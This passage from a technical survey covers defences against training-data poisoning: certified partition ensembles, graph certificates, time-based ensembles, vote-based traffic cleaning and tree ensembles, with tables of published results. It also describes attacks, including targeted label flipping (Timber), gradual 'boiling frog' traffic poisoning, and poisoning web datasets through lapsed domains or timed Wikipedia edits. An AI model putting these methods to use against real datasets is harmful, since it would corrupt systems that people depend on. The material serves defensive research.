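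It is hard to find how many changes to the training data are needed to change each model's prediction. Hammoudeh and Lowd retrain a model once for each training point, leaving that point out. If the prediction never changes, changing it takes at least two deletions. To prove that it takes at least three, they would also have to leave out every pair of points, which means training 19,900 more models for a model trained on 200 points. They therefore stop at two, and their experiments cover only deletions. On Spambase, a collection of about 4,100 training emails, using these lower bounds with overlapping parts of the training data still certified more predictions than counting votes did in the two settings with the least data per model.

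### The attacker's cheapest way to win

EnsembleCert extends the idea to flipped labels and any number of classes. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues introduced it in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, starting from the semi-supervised version of Deep Partition Aggregation.

The calculation needs the number of flipped labels it takes to switch each model's vote to each class, because an attacker may have several useful ways to change the same model's vote. Suppose "cat" leads "dog". Switching a vote from "cat" to "dog" narrows the lead by two votes. Switching it from "cat" to "fox" narrows the lead by only one, but may take far fewer flips if the model already scores "fox" almost as high as "cat". Switching a vote from "fox" to "dog" also narrows the lead by one.

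The attacker can choose at most one option per model and wants to overturn the lead with the fewest flipped labels. This is a multiple-choice knapsack problem, which dynamic programming solves. The program goes through the models one at a time and records the fewest flips found so far that narrow the lead by one vote, by two votes, and so on. For m models and K classes, the running time grows in proportion to K × m², whereas trying every combination would take time exponential in m.

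For each rival class, the program only checks whether that class overtakes the original winner. An attack meant to make "dog" win might put "fox" first instead, but the prediction has still changed, and the search for "fox" will find an attack that needs no more flips. The smallest number of flips over all rivals is therefore correct, and the certificate is one flip less.

Since changing a model's vote takes at least one flipped label, the certificate is never smaller than the one from counting votes. The two are equal when a single flip per model can change enough votes.

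### Getting the costs from very wide networks

An ordinary neural network would have to be retrained for every possible set of flipped labels. ScaLabelCert, from the same paper, avoids this by using networks with layers so wide that training them is equivalent to using a kernel method, which classifies an input by its similarity to each training example. It measures similarity with the neural tangent kernel, which compares how the network's outputs for two inputs respond to small changes in its weights, averaged over random starting weights.

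With two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

α₁y₁Q₁ + … + αₙyₙQₙ,

where yᵢ is the label of training example i, Qᵢ is its similarity to the test input, and αᵢ is a weight set by training. This formula describes a support vector machine, which corresponds to a wide network trained with a soft-margin loss.

Flipping a label normally changes the weights α as well. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, LabelCert, that accounts for this by writing the attacker's choice and the resulting training as one mixed-integer linear program. The answer is exact for sufficiently wide networks, but the program is practical only for a few hundred labels.

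ScaLabelCert removes the complication with a setting C, the largest value any αᵢ may take. If the absolute values of each training example's similarities to all the training examples sum to at most 1/C, every αᵢ equals C, whatever the labels are. The prediction is then a vote among the training labels, weighted by similarity.

Suppose six labels contribute 4, 3, 3, 2, −1 and −1 towards the current prediction, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. Flipping the first label lowers the total to 2, and flipping the second as well lowers it to −4, so two flips change the prediction. Flipping the labels with the largest contributions first is always best, because no other set of the same size lowers the total further. The program therefore does little more than sort the labels by contribution.

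A wide network trained with a regularized squared error corresponds to kernel regression instead. Its predictions are also weighted votes whose weights don't depend on the labels, so the same method works. The setting λ controls the regularization, and a small λ lets a few labels dominate the result.

With more than two classes, the sorting method still gives an exact certificate for a single model. Certifying an ensemble requires the number of flipped labels needed to make each model predict one particular class. This is much harder to compute, so Mohgaonkar and colleagues use upper and lower bounds. The lower bounds give a valid certificate, and in the experiments the two bounds led to nearly the same result.

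### Ten parts against a thousand

Mohgaonkar and colleagues tested EnsembleCert on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the task of telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, using Levine and Feizi's pretrained features. The wide network had one convolutional layer for MNIST and one linear hidden layer for CIFAR-10.

Their main result is that, with strongly regularized kernel regression, dividing CIFAR-10 into ten parts certifies a median of 219 flips, while 1,000 parts certify only 173. They report this as a gain of up to 26.5%. The next table adds Levine and Feizi's results from counting the votes of ordinary networks:

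| Data set | New certificate, few parts | New certificate, many parts | Ordinary networks, many parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 219 (10 parts) | 173 (1,000 parts) | 392 (1,000 parts) |
| MNIST | 356 (12 parts) | 82 (1,200 parts) | 485 (1,200 parts) |

Ten parts beat a thousand for these kernel models, but not for partition ensembles in general. Levine and Feizi's large ensembles still have the highest median on both data sets, although the comparison slightly favours the new method because its medians cover only correctly classified images, while Levine and Feizi's cover the whole test set.

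The new certificate makes small ensembles worthwhile. It reaches more than half of Levine and Feizi's median with a hundredth as many models. Counting votes could certify at most five or six flips for an ensemble that small. If all ten CIFAR-10 models agree, an attacker has to change the predictions of five or six of them, so a certificate of 219 flips implies an average of roughly 40 flips per model. That is less than 1% of the 5,000 labels in each part, but about 40 times what the old assumption allows.

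The results depend heavily on the regularization. With λ = 0.01 on CIFAR-10, a few flips could change the vote of a model trained on thousands of labels, so the new certificate was hardly better than counting votes. The median rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. This trend reversed somewhere between λ = 1 and λ = 5. With support vector machines, the CIFAR-10 median barely depended on the number of parts until the parts became so small that one flip could change a model's vote.

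Computing the certificates for CIFAR-10 took about 5 seconds per test image with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500.

### Is it better not to divide the data?

ScaLabelCert can also certify a single model trained on all the labels. On CIFAR-10, a support vector machine trained this way still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, 2% of the training set. Levine and Feizi's ensembles, with at most 1,000 models, can't certify anything beyond 500 flips. On the digits 1 and 7, a single kernel regression model kept a certified accuracy of nearly 80% at the attack size where the best ensemble of such models had none.

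Hammoudeh and Lowd's argument about nearest-neighbour models helps to explain this. Suppose 999 equally similar training examples all support the current prediction. If a single model counts them all, an attacker has to flip 500 labels to change its prediction. If the examples are split among nine models, with 111 each, 56 flips change one model's prediction. The attacker needs to change only a majority of five models, which takes 280 flips.

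Dividing the data therefore roughly halves the guarantee for nearest-neighbour models. The wide networks in ScaLabelCert are essentially weighted nearest-neighbour models, so they should see a similar loss, although unequal weights and differences in accuracy change the exact figure. This comparison requires knowing how many flipped labels it takes to change the single model's prediction. Nobody has an efficient way to compute a useful estimate of that number for a large ordinary network, but dividing the data gives a guarantee without it.

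### What the guarantee leaves out

EnsembleCert's results cover only flipped labels. The images must be trustworthy, since the models share features learned from all of them. In principle, the same knapsack calculation could use the number of images an attacker must alter to change each model's vote, but Mohgaonkar and colleagues say efficient methods for computing those numbers don't exist yet.

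The number of flipped labels each model can withstand is also exact only for infinitely wide networks. If w is the width of a network's narrowest layer, the difference between its output and the support vector machine's shrinks, with high probability, roughly in proportion to ln(w)/√w. A real network could therefore decide a close case differently. A defender can avoid this problem by using the kernel method itself as the base classifier, because the certificate then applies directly.

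For networks of ordinary width, Mohgaonkar and colleagues used a method by Sosnin and colleagues, which tracks the range of values that each weight could take during training if an attacker flipped up to r labels. These ranges can become too wide to prove anything after a few training steps. In a test with linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 and only a few parts, EnsembleCert still certified substantially more predictions than counting votes did. In a separate comparison of single models, Sosnin and colleagues' method gave much weaker guarantees than ScaLabelCert.

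Choosing C to suit the proof may reduce accuracy. Mohgaonkar and colleagues tried a range of values on CIFAR-10 and call the accuracy at small C competitive. Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* that the method sacrifices clean accuracy to gain scale. Two of them also worked on EnsembleCert.

### Certificates for graphs

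Gosch and colleagues extend partition certificates to data whose examples depend on one another. In a citation network, for example, nodes are scientific papers and edges are citations. A graph neural network predicts a paper's topic from the features of that paper and the papers connected to it. An attacker who adds a false citation can therefore affect what the model learns about several papers.

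The proof for disjoint parts still works despite this dependence, because it requires only that the part an item goes into doesn't depend on any other item the attacker could change. The examples don't have to be independent. Gosch and colleagues therefore separate the data into a trusted portion, which every model may use, and items the attacker may change. A hash function assigns each of these items to a part, using only the item itself and the trusted data. If one change affects at most d parts, r changes can't alter the prediction as long as d × r is no larger than the certificate that counting votes gives for disjoint parts.

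In their method, the trusted data are the nodes and their features. The hash of a node's features determines which part its label goes into. To assign an edge, they join the features of its two nodes in both possible orders, hash each version, and add the results, so the edge goes into the same part whichever node comes first. Each label or edge belongs to exactly one part, so d = 1.

The certificate can cover flipped labels, inserted and deleted edges, or both together. Suppose 60 of 80 models assign a paper to one topic and 12 to a rival that would win a tie. The certificate then covers ⌊(60 − 12 − 1)/2⌋ = 23 changes. If the defender has divided both labels and edges, these can be any mixture of label flips, edge insertions and edge deletions. Moving an edge counts as two changes, so the certificate covers 11 moves. It doesn't cover changes to node features or the insertion of new nodes.

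#### Too few labels and edges to divide

The proof extends easily to graphs, but dividing a graph can leave each model with too little training data. Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 nodes and seven classes, has so few labels that dividing them among 80 models leaves about ten each. The ensemble's accuracy falls to about 40%, compared with 79% for a single graph neural network. Dividing Cora-ML's 7,981 edges into 800 parts leaves about ten edges in each, so almost every node is isolated.

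Gosch and colleagues fill in the missing labels and edges separately for each part. For labels, they first spread the known ones along the graph's edges to neighbouring nodes. They then train a graph neural network on the enlarged set and add its most confident predictions as further labels. For edges, they train a network on the few available and connect nodes that it confidently places in the same class. They can add up to 20 times as many edges as the original graph has.

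This doesn't weaken the certificate. The added labels and edges in a part depend only on the trusted data and that part's own items, so a poisoned item still affects only one model. It may produce many wrong labels within its part, but the proof already assumes the attacker controls that model completely.

With these additions, clean accuracy recovered to around 80% when the certificate covered labels, 76% when it covered edges and 67% when it covered both. The results were similar for three types of graph neural network. Certifying both at once was still impractical on the smaller graphs, because these graphs could support only about ten parts and the ensemble had hardly any certified accuracy against even one change.

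#### How much the graph certificates add

Edge poisoning can't harm a network that ignores the edges and uses only node features. Such a network reaches 74% accuracy on Cora-ML and 73% on PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, while a standard graph neural network reaches 79% and 84%. An edge certificate is therefore useful only where certified accuracy stays above the accuracy of the features-only network. PGNNCert, an earlier partition method for graphs, stayed below that level in every test that Gosch and colleagues ran. Their own method exceeded it, but each model had only about ten real edges on Cora-ML, so most of the gain there probably comes from the added edges rather than the original graph.

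For flipped labels, they compared their method with LabelCert on a two-class version of Cora-ML:

| Share of labels flipped | Partition method | LabelCert |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66.5% ± 17.8 | 68.7% ± 6.8 |
| 10% | 36.2% ± 1.4 | 32.6% ± 2.0 |

These certified accuracies are close, but LabelCert can only handle 20 to 40 labels here, so 5% means one or two flips. The partition method also works on much larger graphs. On ogbn-arxiv, with 169,343 nodes, training took about 41 seconds per part when the certificate covered labels. Covering edges as well takes too much computation on a graph of that size.

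Both ways of filling in missing data assume that connected nodes usually belong to the same class. On artificial graphs, the method began to help when about 60% of edges connected nodes of the same class, and it worked well when more than 70% did. In Cora, another citation network, the figure is 81%. On graphs where most edges connect different classes, spreading labels to neighbours would mostly spread errors, and the defender would need another way to fill in the data.

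The graph certificates still assume that one change gives the attacker control of a whole model. An attack designed for a single graph neural network barely reduced the accuracy of an ensemble of 800, but the attack wasn't adapted to the ensemble, so this is weak evidence about how cautious the certificate is. The assumption may be fairly realistic for labels, because a model that starts with ten labels and derives hundreds more from them could well change its vote after one flip.

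## Splitting training data by the time it was collected

Suppose a spammer sends 500 poisoned emails during one weekend in March. If the defender has divided the year's mail into ten parts by hash, each part receives about 50 of them, so every model trains on poisoned data. If the defender instead trains one model on each month's mail, only the March model is affected. Dividing by date can therefore protect against any number of poisoned points, provided they arrive within a short time.

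### Voting on which traffic to keep

An anomaly detector for network traffic learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm for anything else. Nobody can label millions of packets by hand, so the training traffic usually contains some attacks, which the detector learns as normal. In *Casting out Demons* (2008), Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues use a vote to clean the traffic before training the detector on it. Biggio's group tried bagging on a web intrusion detector three years later.

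One method cuts network traffic into slices of a few hours and trains a small detector, called a micro-model, on each slice. Each micro-model then labels every packet in a further stretch of traffic as normal or abnormal. The method removes any packet whose share of "abnormal" votes exceeds a threshold V, and trains a single final detector on the packets that remain.

The method relies on attacks being brief. A worm outbreak, for example, fades once administrators have patched or disconnected the infected machines. Only the micro-models trained on traffic from the outbreak learn the worm as normal, and the rest vote to remove it. If every unpoisoned micro-model recognizes the attack, the method works as long as the poisoned share of the models is below 1 − V, which is 65% when V = 0.35. A lower threshold tolerates more poison but also removes more unusual but legitimate traffic.

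The tests used 500 hours of real traffic from three hosts, about four million packets in all. The first 300 hours supplied 100 micro-models with three-hour slices, the next 100 hours supplied the traffic to be cleaned, and the last 100 hours served as test data. Cretu and colleagues also swapped the last two sets and averaged the results. They tried two existing detectors, Anagram and Payl, which both look at short sequences of bytes:

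| Detector and host | Attack packets detected without cleaning | Attack packets detected with cleaning | False alarms without cleaning | False alarms with cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagram, www1 | 0% | 100% | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| Anagram, www | 0% | 100% | 0.01% | 0.34% |
| Anagram, lists | 0% | 100% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Payl, www1 | 0% | 76.76% | 0.84% | 6.64% |
| Payl, www | 40% | 61% | 6.02% | 10.43% |
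| Payl, lists | 64.19% | 86.54% | 64.14% | 2.40% |

Anagram originally missed every attack because its training traffic contained the same attacks on forum software as the test traffic. Giving it signatures of known attacks raised its detection rate to only 17–20%.

Attack packets are so rare that even a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. One test set for www1 had about 775,000 packets, of which 99 were attacks, so Anagram's rate of 0.10% means roughly eight false alarms for every attack packet, and Payl's 6.64% means more than 500. Cretu and colleagues propose sending suspicious packets to a heavily monitored copy of the server, which can confirm or dismiss the alarm automatically. If this copy is 44 times slower than the original, the average request to www1 takes only 4% longer with Anagram but almost four times as long with Payl.

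These results come from the best settings, with V between 0.15 and 0.45, and cover the few kinds of attack the group had found in its own traffic. For Anagram on www1, three-hour slices worked best at V = 0.15, while slices of three to 12 hours worked equally well at V = 0.45. Shorter slices give more votes, but each micro-model needs enough traffic to learn from.

The method offers no certificate, because the vote only decides which packets to keep. The final detector is still trained on any poisoned packets that the vote fails to remove.

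### Counting months instead of points

Temporal Aggregation keeps the ensemble and lets it vote on each new input. Wang and Feizi train its base classifiers on data from different time frames. They measure an attack in two ways:

- **Earliness** is how long before the prediction the attack began.
- **Duration** is how long the attack lasted.

Suppose a defender has ten spam filters, each trained on one month's mail from January to October. They vote on each email, and ties count as "spam". When an email arrives at the start of November, eight filters vote "legitimate" and two vote "spam". If an attacker had been active during any two calendar months, at most two filters would have been trained on poisoned mail. In the worst case, both would switch from "legitimate" to "spam", and the email would still be delivered by a vote of 6 to 4.

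The guarantee holds for any number of poisoned emails in those two months, because the proof already assumes that the attacker completely controls both filters. If the emails were instead divided into ten parts by hash, the same vote of 8 to 2 would certify the prediction against only two inserted emails. The monthly filters also provide that guarantee, because an inserted email affects only the filter for its own month.

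An attack can also begin mid-month. One that runs from mid-March to mid-May lasts two months but affects three filters, and could turn a vote of 8 to 2 into 5 to 5. To cover every two-month attack, the defender needs a vote of at least 9 to 1. Shorter periods reduce the share of filters that such an attack can affect. With weekly filters, it affects at most ten out of about 43, or 23% instead of 30%, but each filter has only a quarter as much mail to learn from.

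Earliness depends on which filters disagree. If the two "spam" votes come from September and October, the prediction is safe against any attack that began on or after 1 July. Such an attack could control four filters, but two of them already vote "spam", so the result is 6 to 4 at worst. If the two "spam" votes come from January and February, the prediction is safe only if the attack began on or after 1 September.

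Earliness is useful when the defender knows when outsiders first gained access to the data. For example, a company that opened a public submission form in September can treat all data collected before then as clean. Duration is more useful when someone is likely to notice an attack and stop it.

Wang and Feizi tested the method by simulating a service that collects data continuously and regularly deploys updated models. As with disjoint parts, an attack that reaches at least half of the models can defeat even a unanimous vote.

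### What a patient attacker can do

Cretu and colleagues tested a prolonged attack themselves. They put one particular attack packet into every slice of training traffic and into the traffic to be cleaned, then ran Anagram with V = 0.35:

| Host | Attack packets detected, brief attacks only | Attack packets detected, prolonged attack |
|---|---|---|
| www1 | 100% | 29.29% |
| www | 100% | 38.27% |
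| lists | 100% | 35.80% |

All the micro-models had learned the packet as normal, so none voted to remove it. False alarms stayed the same or fell slightly, so the operator would have had no sign that anything was wrong. If one copy per slice is enough, 100 packets would poison all 100 micro-models, a small fraction of the more than two million that www1 received in those 300 hours.

A persistent attack that kept changing did much less harm. The group generated 2,100 disguised versions of a piece of attack code, put 20 into each slice and added the last 100 to the traffic to be cleaned. Every micro-model flagged those 100 as abnormal, and detection did not get worse. For this kind of detector, the same byte sequences must recur in most slices before the vote accepts them.

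To counter prolonged attacks, the group has each site build a second model from the traffic its own vote has rejected and share it with the other sites. If a site has learned an attack as normal, another site's model of rejected traffic may contain that attack, and the first site can then remove it from its model of normal traffic. In tests with one poisoned host and two clean ones, this raised the average detection rate from 45–52% to 100%.

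Comparing the models directly does this in less than half a minute, but it roughly doubled or tripled the false alarms, because traffic that is normal at one site may be abnormal at another. Rechecking the training packets took 11 to 33 minutes but avoided this increase. Both methods assume that at least one site has caught the attack. With either method, a dishonest participant can also share a model that makes the other sites discard legitimate traffic, a problem the group leaves for later work.

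Attackers can also increase the poisoning gradually. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studied a detector that learns the usual pattern of traffic volumes in a large network. The attacker adds meaningless traffic to one route, so that the detector learns to treat large variations there as normal and later misses a flood of traffic meant to knock a service offline. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of such floods. Adding 10% more traffic for a week raised this to 24%. In a "boiling frog" attack, the attacker increased the volume by only 5% from week to week and had a 50% chance of escaping detection after three weeks.

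An ensemble of weekly detectors would resist the same attack better than this single detector did. Three poisoned weeks out of 12 leave nine clean votes, and the first poisoned week does little damage because the attack starts gently. To win the vote, the attacker would have to poison more than half of the weeks strongly enough to change each detector's decision, which would mean starting earlier and continuing for longer.

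The size of that obstacle depends on the attacker. Worm outbreaks end, but spammers send mail all year. If 1% of each month's mail consists of the dictionary emails described earlier, every monthly filter is poisoned to the same degree, as with full-size replicates, and voting cannot correct the errors they share.

A long attack doesn't require constant effort either. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues point out that English Wikipedia copies all its articles on the 1st and 20th of each month, and an attacker can predict when a given article will be copied. Moderators usually undo malicious edits within minutes, but an edit made just before the article is copied stays in that copy permanently.

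A single edit of this kind is the ideal case for Temporal Aggregation, because it affects only one period however much text the attacker inserts. But an attacker who returns twice a month can poison every copy with a few minutes' work each time. If duration is measured from the first poisoned point to the last, this attack is very long, and the certificate doesn't cover it.

### Why the dates have to be right

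Everything above assumes that a poisoned point carries the date on which the attacker introduced it. If the defender sorts emails by the date in the header, which the sender's computer writes, a spammer can poison all ten monthly filters in one afternoon by sending ten emails, one dated in each month from January to October. The defender should instead sort emails by the time its own server received them.

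Data from the web are harder to date. Many large image collections are only lists of web addresses with captions, and users have to download the images themselves. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker can buy a lapsed domain name and replace the images at the listed addresses. They could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. An image listed as dating from 2019 could therefore have been replaced last week, and an attacker who bought a few domains could poison images from every recorded year at once.

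Sorting by download time doesn't solve this problem. If a defender downloads the whole collection in one week, every image has the same reliable date, so the images can't be divided by date. To rely on older dates, the defender needs a copy of the file saved at the time, or a cryptographic hash recorded then, which is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the file does. Six of the ten collections that Carlini and colleagues examined have since adopted their recommended checks.

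Such checks also reject harmless changes, such as a website resizing its pictures. Carlini and colleagues found that about 175 million images in LAION-400M, or 43% of the total, had changed within five months of the collection's release. They looked at a few thousand of the domains involved and found no sign of an attack. A defender who insists on unchanged files could thus lose much of the data even if nobody has tampered with it.

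### When old models go out of date

Hashing gives every model a similar mixture of data, while dividing by date gives each model data from a different period. This does little harm if the task stays the same, but spam, malware and network traffic all change. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, note that malware classifiers can soon become outdated because both malicious and harmless software evolve.

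Suppose a new kind of fraudulent email appears in September. Of the ten monthly filters, only those for September and October were trained on it, and the other eight may all classify it as legitimate. The ensemble is then wrong by 8 votes to 2, and its wrong answer has a certificate. If the defender keeps the ten most recent filters and adds a new one each month, the fraud has to be around for five months before the "spam" votes can tie and win. The same property that makes the ensemble robust causes this delay. The defender can't tell from the votes alone whether a change that began two months ago is genuine or an attack.

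Cleaning traffic by vote has a similar drawback. At V = 0.35, with equally weighted models, a packet is kept only if at least 65 of the 100 micro-models accept it. If models that haven't seen a new web page classify its traffic as abnormal, the page must have been in use for about 195 of the 300 hours, or eight days, for that traffic to be kept. Otherwise the final detector isn't trained on it and raises false alarms when people visit the page. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection via Self-Calibration and Dynamic Updating*, a later paper by Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues, studies how such detectors could calibrate and update themselves without a human operator.

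A defender can let only recent models vote, or give recent models more weight, but this weakens the guarantee. If data older than six months are useless, six monthly models can withstand at most two poisoned months when the rival class wins ties. Splitting the same six months into weeks would waste less clean data at the start and end of an attack, but an attack that lasts more than three months would still affect a majority of the models.

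Regular updating can also carry poison from one period to the next. In the system that Yang and colleagues study, the existing detector selects the new files that differ most from its training data, and the classifier and detector then learn from them. Some of these files come from sharing platforms where anyone can upload software. If a detector poisoned in March helps to choose the training files for April, the March attack can affect the April model even if the attacker has stopped. Temporal Aggregation's certificate would then count one poisoned month when there are two or more.

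The selection of data for each period must therefore not depend on models trained in other periods. With that separation, the certificate also covers an attacker who watches the models and adjusts the poison in response. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) criticizes earlier certified defences for concentrating on attackers who don't adapt in this way. But Temporal Aggregation's certificate holds for even the worst possible poison within the permitted months, so adapting the poison gains the attacker nothing.

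## Random forests and small ensembles on tabular data

A random forest is already a bagged ensemble, so if bagging alone protects against poisoning, a plain forest should resist it. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) tested this on tabular data.

### Random attacks on forests

They used four data sets with two classes each. Musk2 describes the shapes of molecules, some of which are musks. The other three contain Android apps (malware or not), emails (Spambase) and measurements from eye scans (diabetic damage or not). They first balanced the classes, then altered a randomly chosen 10% to 35% of the training points.

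Three of the attacks changed some of a point's features, by setting them to zero, giving them values typical of the other class, or giving them impossible values. The fourth flipped the label.

The defence trains a whole forest on each of several disjoint parts of the data and lets the forests vote. Earlier partition ensembles often used hundreds of models, but this one used between 3 and 21 forests. The table shows accuracy before and after the attacker flipped 35% of the labels:

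| Data set | Training points | One plain forest | 3 forests | 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 1,628 | 91.9% → 69.5% | 91.1% → 75.7% | 88.2% → 81.4% |
| Android apps | 11,607 | 98.8% → 76.3% | 98.5% → 84.0% | 97.1% → 96.2% |
| Spambase | 2,901 | 94.9% → 77.5% | 93.4% → 83.8% | 90.1% → 90.2% |
| Eye scans | 864 | 69.9% → 52.3% | 68.8% → 58.6% | 67.6% → 58.3% |

Bagging alone gave poor protection against flipped labels. On Musk2, the plain forest lost 22.4 points, and using three forests reduced the loss by 7.0. In *New Pre-print*, a summary of an earlier version of the work, Bena (2022) reports rounder figures. Plain forests lost up to 25 points, and using three forests reduced the loss by 10.

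Anisetti and colleagues mostly report how much accuracy each ensemble loses compared with training on clean data. This measure favours large ensembles, which start with lower accuracy because each forest trains on less data. With 10% of the Spambase labels flipped, an ensemble of 21 forests lost no accuracy but classified only 90.5% of the emails correctly, compared with 91.7% for the plain forest and 93.1% for three forests, the best result. A small ensemble is therefore the better choice for a defender who expects little poison.

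The attacks on features lowered the plain forest's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, so there was almost nothing to defend against. Going from 3 to 21 forests lowered accuracy by a further 2.8 points. Some of these attacks were weaker than they look, because setting a feature to zero does nothing if it is already zero, and about 92% of the values in the Android data are zero.

### Why flipped labels survive bagging

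When 35% of the Musk2 labels are flipped, about 35% of the labels in each tree's bootstrap replicate are wrong, because full-size replicates don't confine the flipped labels to a few trees.

A decision tree sorts its training points by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features, such as whether an email contains more than five exclamation marks. The trees in a forest usually keep splitting until each final group, or leaf, contains only one class or very few points. A new input follows the same questions to a leaf and receives that leaf's label. A point with a flipped label keeps its ordinary features, so it sits among genuine points, and new inputs will land in its leaf. A point with impossible feature values tends to end up away from normal inputs, and if it shares a leaf with them, its label is still correct.

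A random forest's vote can only average over the labels of training points near the input. The trees use different splits, which adds some variety, but they all rely on the same nearby points, each of which appears in 63% of the replicates. If most of the nearby labels happen to be among those the attacker flipped, most trees will misclassify the input.

A simplified model shows how much this matters. Suppose a prediction follows the majority of a few equally important training labels, all of which were correct before the attack:

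| Labels that decide the prediction | Wrong with 10% flipped | Wrong with 35% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 35% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 7 | 0.3% | 20% |
| 21 | practically never | 8% |

This probably also explains why disjoint parts help. Random flips leave each of the 21 parts with about 35% wrong labels, so splitting the data doesn't isolate the poison here. But no two forests share a training point, which means the vote of 21 forests depends on at least 21 different labels. The drawback is that some of those labels come from points further from the one being classified, which matters less when the data set is large. That fits the results, as the Android data gained the most and the eye scans, with about 41 training points per forest, gained little.

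If this account is right, a single forest with larger leaves should have some of the same benefit, because each leaf would average over more labels. Anisetti and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

A vote count also could not certify their results. It can certify an ensemble of 21 forests against at most ten flips, and the attacker in the Musk2 test made 570.

### Timber: choosing the most damaging labels

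Flipping labels at random is a weak attack. *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, by Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, assumes a stronger attacker who knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings, and who looks for the most damaging labels to flip.

The obvious way to choose which labels to flip is greedy. The attacker flips one label, retrains the tree, measures its accuracy, and restores the label. After trying every label, the attacker permanently flips the one that reduced accuracy the most, then repeats the process. With 5,000 training points and 500 flips, this requires training up to 2.5 million trees.

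Timber finds the same flips with less work, because a single flip usually changes only a small part of a tree. At each step, the training algorithm picks the question with the highest information gain, which is the amount by which the answer reduces the mixture of classes. The gain depends only on how many points of each class fall on each side, so there are only four kinds of flip to consider for each question: a positive or negative label, on the left or the right. In one of the paper's examples, the best question has a gain of 0.16, and the four kinds of flip would change it to 0.05, 0.07, 0.31 or 0.44. If another question would have a higher gain after the flip, the tree changes at that point.

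Timber calculates this for every question as the tree is built. To test a flip, it follows the point down from the top of the tree to the first question that the flip would replace, and retrains only the branch below. If the first question divides 1,000 points into groups of 400 and 600, and the flip affects only the question applied to the 400, Timber doesn't retrain the branch for the other 600.

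A faster version first tries the flips that require retraining on the fewest points, and accepts the first one that lowers accuracy. For a forest, both versions average the number of points to retrain on across the trees and measure the damage to the forest's combined vote. Poisoning 10% of Musk2 took 1 hour 41 minutes with Timber and 29 minutes with the faster version, while the greedy method had not finished after ten hours.

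The attacker could flip only labels of the positive class, up to 10% of the training set. Calzavara and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and have a maximum of 1. They also tested two defences. One gives each training point the label of its nearest neighbours if enough of them agree. The other is hash bagging, the method by Chen and colleagues described earlier, with 5 to 40 models, each trained on 2.5% to 20% of the data.

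| Data set | Clean | After Timber | With relabelling | With hash bagging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Wine | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

Across both versions of the attack, hash bagging recovered 0.15 on average and left a loss of 0.16. It restored the full score only on the breast cancer data, where a decision tree with a single split already scores 0.95.

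Accuracy on Spambase fell 13 points, from 94% to 81%. In tests by Anisetti and colleagues, random flips of the same size had lowered a plain forest's accuracy by about 3 points, although their forests and their version of the data were different.

The Musk2 result looks worse than a 10% budget suggests. Only 15% of the data points are musks, and musk appears to be the positive class, judging by the scores. If so, the attacker would have flipped about 65% of all the musk labels, and a vote among models trained on these labels could not be expected to identify musks well. Accuracy fell only from 96% to 88% because a model that never predicts musk is still right 85% of the time.

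Unlike Breiman, Calzavara and colleagues also trained their forests without bootstrap sampling, so every tree was trained on every training point. Their experiment therefore shows how vulnerable trees are to chosen flips, but doesn't test whether bagging would have helped.

The hash bagging results, by contrast, probably understate the damage an attacker could do by searching for flips that harm the ensemble itself. The attacker chose the flips to damage an undefended forest, and the defender then trained a different ensemble on the flipped data. None of this contradicts the certificate for hash bagging, which can cover at most 20 flips with 40 models, because flipping 10% of the Spambase training labels means 368 flips.

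### Spreading risky points on purpose

Hashing spreads poisoned points roughly evenly, but only by chance. A defender who can guess which points an attacker would choose could spread those points deliberately. *Robust ML model ensembles via risk-driven anti-clustering of training data* (Mauri, Apolloni and Damiani, 2023) does this with a risk score for each training point.

The defender first trains a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary, on the whole training set. The points closest to the boundary determine where it lies, so they receive the highest risk. The defender then removes them, trains again, gives the next group a slightly lower risk, and continues for ten rounds. The remaining points receive a risk of zero.

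Anti-clustering divides the data into equal parts whose members are as different from one another as possible, so similar points end up in different parts. If an attacker flips the label of one point, the models trained on its close neighbours can outvote the model trained on the wrong label.

Mauri and colleagues divide the distance between two points by the higher of their two risk scores. This is meant to separate risky points, but it can group them together instead. Suppose two risky and two safe points are all a distance of 1 apart, and the division reduces every distance that involves a risky point to 0.1. If each part holds one risky and one safe point, the total internal distance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. If one part holds both risky points and the other holds both safe points, the total is 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so a method that maximizes the total puts the risky points together. Mauri and colleagues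 also add the risk score as an extra feature, which increases the distance between risky and safe points and so favours mixing them. It is therefore hard to tell from the formula how evenly the risk is spread across the parts.

Their experiments used neural networks rather than trees. One task was telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with 13,007 training images in 15 parts. The attacker relabelled ones as sevens, starting with the riskiest:

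| Labels flipped | One network | Random parts | Risk-based parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6% | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| 3.3% | 97.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| 10% | 96.4% | 97.7% | 99.0% |
| 20% | 95.2% | 94.4% | 97.6% |
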